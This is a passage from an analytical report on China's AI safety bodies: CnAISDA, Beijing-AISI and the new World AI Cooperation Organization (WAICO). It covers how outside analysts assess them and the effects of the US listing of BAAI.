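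A foreign researcher may therefore meet much the same group of Chinese experts through either body. But CnAISDA claims to act for China, while AIR Net's members are individual scholars who can cooperate without asking their governments to recognise anything. Zeng's approach makes it easier to bring in foreign academics, but it gives Beijing-AISI no standing to make agreements with foreign governments.

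### The American listing of BAAI

American trade policy has made technical cooperation harder. In March 2025, a month after CnAISDA's launch, the United States placed BAAI, a CnAISDA member, on the Entity List, a list of foreign organisations to which people and companies under American jurisdiction may not sell goods or transfer technology. The US government generally justifies a listing by citing ties to foreign military activity.

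The list doesn't forbid non-commercial contact, so an American researcher can still talk to someone from BAAI at a conference. But Elmgren and colleagues explain that the exact limits are unclear in a technical field such as AI, and they are sure that the listing will have a chilling effect. Joint testing could be especially difficult, because it may require the partners to exchange unpublished methods, software or access to a model, and a cautious lawyer might treat any of these as a transfer of technology. A general discussion of AI risks is less likely to raise this problem, so the listing may push cooperation towards the kind of event that CnAISDA already holds.

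It applies to BAAI, not to CnAISDA as a whole, and does not directly affect Beijing-AISI. But an American institute that wanted to work with the full CnAISDA network would have to find a way to avoid involving BAAI, one of its eight members.

The issue persisted into July 2026, when Alvin Wang Graylin of the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis attended WAIC and found that export controls and such listings had replaced tariffs as the main complaint of the Chinese people he met. Their most common request was for Washington to remove companies from its lists as a sign of goodwill. Several also argued that limits on access to advanced chips harm safety, because developers short of computing power have less to spare for testing. This trade-off is plausible, though the argument also suits people who want more chips.

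### A new intergovernmental organisation

China has also built a much larger diplomatic forum for AI, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Twenty-nine countries signed an agreement to establish it in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for China, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended. The agreement describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation, guided by the purposes of the UN Charter, that will promote cooperation on AI and steer AI in a "beneficial, safe and equitable direction", according to China Daily's *Agreement on global AI organization signed* (2026).

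WAICO's founding members include Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Brazil and Ethiopia, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). No major Western democracy signed. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that Xi called WAICO a response to the call of the Global South. In the same speech, he promised 5,000 AI training places over five years for people from developing countries, and cooperation centres for regional groups such as the African Union.

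This agenda is mostly about access to AI and the skills to use it. Graylin and colleagues describe WAICO as an "infrastructure-and-capacity initiative", and the founding agreement as reported contains no programme for testing frontier models. WAICO therefore doesn't duplicate the technical work of CnAISDA's members. But it competes with CnAISDA for political attention and, unlike CnAISDA, has member governments, a founding agreement and Xi's public backing.

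CnAISDA held its workshop two days after the signing ceremony. Tsinghua's account of that evening doesn't mention WAICO. Many of the best-funded AISIs belong to governments that did not sign the WAICO agreement, so a separate channel to them is still useful to China.

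## How outside analysts judge CnAISDA and Beijing-AISI's place

Outsiders have written little about CnAISDA. The longest study is the June 2025 paper by Singer, Elmgren and Guest, published with the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank. All three also wrote the October 2025 follow-up, and Elmgren and Guest wrote the 2024 survey of possible Chinese counterparts, so the three works aren't independent of one another. The main independent accounts come from DigiChina and from Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy.

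### What the analysts looked at

For the 2024 survey *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, Elmgren and Guest first looked for institutions named in English-language work on Chinese AI governance. They then searched in Chinese for two translations of "AI safety institute", and for "AI safety" combined with words for testing, standards and international cooperation, and searched Chinese government websites for the same terms. To qualify, an institution had to have close links to the government and perform at least one core AISI function. If that function was a secondary part of its work, they wanted more than one sign of activity, such as several publications.

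*Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, a survey published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), rated five institutions as most promising: CAICT, Shanghai AI Laboratory, BAAI, Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, and TC260, a committee of China's national standards body. Four months later, the first three were CnAISDA members and the fourth was part of another member. In August 2025, IAPS added a note to the survey, fairly pointing out that it had described most of the network. The survey's method was good at finding established organisations with a public record, but it could not show which of them officials trusted, and it put new bodies at a disadvantage. The survey placed Beijing-AISI, then only weeks old, in a final group of "nascent" institutions.

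DigiChina published its article five days before the Paris launch and had much less evidence to draw on. It used CnAISDA's English website (which had many dead links), a list of summit side events, a registration page and a few mentions on Chinese social media. The list and the registration page both called CnAISDA "the Chinese equivalent of the AI Safety Institute". DigiChina concluded that CnAISDA was effectively a consortium and found no clear sign that it was a government office. It left open whether CnAISDA's description of itself had official support, which a website alone could not establish.

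A February 2025 Geopolitechs post describes CnAISDA as a loose network that is "not even a concrete organization". The writer attended several side events in Paris and heard Chinese participants' impressions firsthand, in public and in private, but CnAISDA had only just appeared. The post also contains no details from CnAISDA's launch event.

The Carnegie paper has the broadest evidence. Singer and colleagues conducted dozens of interviews and surveyed hundreds of Chinese-language media reports and Communist Party documents. Interviews can reveal rumours, rivalries and motives that official texts omit, which makes the paper the best source on how CnAISDA came about. Interviews are less reliable on how much CnAISDA matters, because people close to a new organisation have reasons to think it important. The October 2025 follow-up by Elmgren and colleagues relies largely on the same research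 and adds events from that summer.

MIRI's April 2026 paper is a three-page memo that compiles Chinese statements in favour of cooperation on AI. It covers CnAISDA in one bullet point and cites the Carnegie paper for the network's leadership. It wrongly dates CnAISDA's founding to the month the Carnegie paper came out, which may explain the mistake. The memo is useful evidence that prominent Chinese figures talk about extreme risks. But MIRI was looking for encouraging statements, so the memo can't show how typical those statements are or whether CnAISDA has achieved anything.

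### A victory for safety experts?

Singer and colleagues call CnAISDA's emergence "a significant victory" for the Chinese experts who had long warned about catastrophic AI risks. These experts now have a formal platform for speaking on China's behalf abroad. Singer and colleagues argue that this role also gives the experts political capital to use in debates about regulation at home, and they expect most of CnAISDA's effect to come through its members in this way rather than from the association's own actions.

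They also see signs that the group may already be influencing China's leaders. In April 2025 the Politburo, the Party's top decision-making body after its Standing Committee, held a study session on AI. The official summary warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for systems for technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response.

The session shows that China's leaders were hearing about serious risks, but it is no evidence that CnAISDA influenced them. Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, a report on WAIC 2025, identifies the expert who briefed the Politburo as Zheng Nanning, a professor at Xi'an Jiaotong University, which is not a CnAISDA member. Zheng does share some of the network's concerns, as he warned at WAIC that people could lose control of AI that improves itself.

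Singer and colleagues are more cautious than the word "victory" suggests. They think the government supports CnAISDA mainly because it wants to take part in global discussions, and they describe concern about frontier AI as a minority position in Chinese policy. They proposed WAIC 2025 as an early test of the network's influence at home, based on whether top leaders would engage seriously with frontier safety and whether concrete commitments would follow.

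According to Concordia AI, CnAISDA hosted the conference's first plenary devoted to AI safety. The head of a major state-affiliated think tank warned there that people could misuse AI to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. China also released a Global AI Governance Action Plan with detailed safety proposals, but it was unclear how anyone would implement them. By October, Elmgren and colleagues had concluded that CnAISDA had "so far taken little substantive action" on risks of global scale and was "more of an engagement platform than a supervision system".

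Geopolitechs had published a similar assessment in February. Its author expected CnAISDA mainly to represent China in talks with foreign institutes and thought it unlikely to test models soon. The two sides agree on most of the facts but disagree about the value of a platform with no other powers. Singer and colleagues count it as progress because people worried about catastrophic risk gained standing they had lacked. The Geopolitechs author doubts that a list of leading institutions means much unless it comes with a clear agenda, concrete actions, and enough authority and resources.

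### Staff, budget and authority

The comparison with Britain supports Geopolitechs' point about resources. The British institute has £50 million a year and more than 100 staff. CnAISDA has nothing comparable and could not have run the British testing programme, however committed its leading experts were.

But this comparison leaves out what the members can do. Several of them evaluate models, and Singapore has worked with BAAI on red-teaming, or deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. A foreign institute looking for a technical partner can approach a member directly. A fairer comparison would be between the British institute and the relevant teams at all eight members, but nobody has published figures for those teams.

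The members also use different definitions of safety in their evaluations. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* reproduces the 17 "safety and values" categories of FlagEval, BAAI's testing platform, as they stood in 2024. Some, such as leaking private data or helping with cyberattacks, would be familiar to a British evaluator. Others cover harming China's national image, departing from Marxism or undermining "family virtues". Shanghai AI Laboratory's SALAD-Bench is closer to British and American work, and includes tests of whether a model will help users with biological, chemical and cyber weapons. China therefore has more testing capacity than CnAISDA's lack of staff suggests, but only part of it addresses the risks that CnAISDA discusses abroad.

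CnAISDA's lack of authority is harder to make up for. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, must review generative AI products before companies can offer them to the public, and TC260 writes the standard that specifies the tests. Neither body belongs to CnAISDA. Elmgren and Guest judged in the 2024 survey that if China ever blocked a model on safety grounds, the decision would probably come from the regulator.

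The situation had changed little by June 2026, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, which maps the agencies that might take part in talks between China and the United States. It calls CnAISDA an "emerging technical network" and finds that China "still lacks a clearly empowered frontier-AI risk evaluator". It finds a similar gap in Washington. The American institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has more expertise in testing frontier models than any other part of the US government, but it can't license them or block their release, and AI companies work with it voluntarily. An AISI can therefore be useful without regulatory power, but CnAISDA stands out because it also lacks its own testing team.

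### What government backing adds

Elmgren and colleagues report that an official of the National Development and Reform Commission confirmed government support for CnAISDA. This is better evidence than the earlier assurances from CnAISDA's side, because it came from a serving official of a powerful agency.

Geopolitechs had suggested that the government might not have decided on its approach to AI safety, or might prefer to leave things as they were. The confirmation counts against this, because by October 2025 the government had at least decided to acknowledge its support for CnAISDA. This makes the network a more credible contact for foreign institutes, as Singer and colleagues had argued.

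The confirmation doesn't establish what authority or resources the network has. An official can endorse a network without giving it money or a mandate, and Elmgren and colleagues still called its relationship with the government ambiguous after reporting the confirmation. The British institute, by comparison, is part of a government department, so it is clear who funds it and whom it answers to.

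### Avoiding a single winner

Analysts explain CnAISDA's coalition structure mainly by the number of institutions that could have claimed its role. CAICT, Shanghai AI Laboratory and BAAI all had relevant experience, and Tsinghua had the best-known experts. If the government had chosen one, that institution would have gained prestige and foreign contacts at the others' expense. Singer and colleagues argue that a coalition meant the government did not have to "pick winners". The government could also decide later which institution, if any, should take on harder tasks such as testing Chinese companies' models.

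Geopolitechs describes the same structure as a possible sign that China's research institutions lacked unified leadership on AI safety. The two explanations are compatible, since an undecided government has good reason to keep its options open. Both are inferences from CnAISDA's structure, and neither account quotes an official who gives its explanation.

The government avoided giving one institution the title of China's AISI, but it did not give all the coalition's members an equal place. Singer and colleagues call Tsinghua the network's "clear intellectual and organizational nucleus".

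None of these analysts explains why Beijing-AISI was left out, so any answer is inference. The "no winner" argument isn't a sufficient explanation by itself, because the easiest way to avoid choosing between rivals is to admit them all, and adding one more member would have taken little effort. The reason also can't be that CnAISDA had enough institutions from Beijing or objected to municipal ones, because six of its eight members are based in the city, and one of them, BAAI, is funded by both the Beijing municipal government and the science ministry.

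The argument is stronger if it also covers the Shanghai AI Safety and Governance Laboratory, the other new city body that observers had seen as a candidate for national status. CnAISDA left out both bodies. Admitting only one would have favoured its city, and admitting both would have brought any rivalry between them into the network. CnAISDA lost little expertise by leaving them out, because Shanghai AI Laboratory had helped found the Shanghai body, and Zeng Yi and his deputy could take part through CASIA and CAICT.

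The explanation may be simpler. Both bodies were less than a year old and had produced little. A member called "Beijing-AISI" might also have confused foreign governments about which organisation was China's AISI. Any of these could have been enough, and there is no evidence that anyone formally considered and rejected Beijing-AISI.

### How analysts see Beijing-AISI

No analyst has yet studied Beijing-AISI the way Carnegie studied CnAISDA. It usually gets only a few lines in work about a national institute. In *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, Elmgren and Guest saw little activity so far from Beijing-AISI and similar new bodies but thought they could become promising partners "once they are more established".

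A month later, Elmgren and Guest speculated about who might lead a Chinese AISI. They called Andrew Yao "a natural choice" and mentioned Zeng later in their article, citing his experience of working with foreigners. They also noticed that a slide at Beijing-AISI's announcement ceremony listed Yang Yaodong, a Peking University researcher who works on keeping AI under human control, among the institute's "core research forces", so it could draw on people outside Zeng's own group. They suggested that China might form a consortium from existing institutions, which is roughly what happened.

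The clearest description of Beijing-AISI's place comes from Singer and colleagues, who write that it "functions like an AISI for the Beijing municipality". This explains how it can exist alongside CnAISDA, which represents the country abroad. The description also fits the institute's municipal supervisor and its stated work on evaluation. It is less informative about the institute's performance, because Singer and colleagues give no staff numbers, budget or list of tested models for Beijing-AISI, the kind of evidence they used to compare CnAISDA with the British institute.

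It may also make that role sound too local, given the national aims in the Liu Chao Lab profile and the institute's 2024 meeting with the British AISI. Still, analysts writing about national policy have paid Beijing-AISI less attention since CnAISDA appeared. The Asia Society briefing's opening summary lists CnAISDA among the Chinese bodies with a stake in frontier AI, alongside eight ministries, agencies and the military, but doesn't mention Beijing-AISI.

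### The forecast that CnAISDA would be replaced

In September 2025 Geopolitechs, a newsletter that had doubted CnAISDA at its launch, predicted that the association would be replaced. Its article *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* says that the planned world AI organisation, now called WAICO, was "set to replace" CnAISDA as China's main vehicle for AI safety governance. Geopolitechs reasoned that the Cyberspace Administration would go on regulating AI at home, while WAICO would represent China and its allies abroad, including at the UN.

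CnAISDA held a workshop two days after WAICO was founded in July 2026. In its report on the workshop, the Institute for AI International Governance wrote that CnAISDA, "representing China", would strengthen its cooperation with AI safety institutions around the world. The workshop's organisers evidently did not think WAICO had taken over their work.

But July was too early for a decisive test, because WAICO had hardly begun to operate and could not yet have replaced anything. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), an August article from a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, reports that eight more countries joined shortly after the 29 founders and that WAICO was still settling its leadership and governance.

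The forecast could still come true in a weaker form, because WAICO already has far more political support than CnAISDA, and Chinese officials may come to prefer it for most diplomacy on AI, including safety. With 37 member countries, WAICO is less suited to CnAISDA's narrower job of acting as China's own counterpart to the British or Singaporean institute. The forecast will be easier to judge once WAICO has a leadership and a work programme, because foreign AISIs that want to discuss model testing with China will then have to choose which body to contact.
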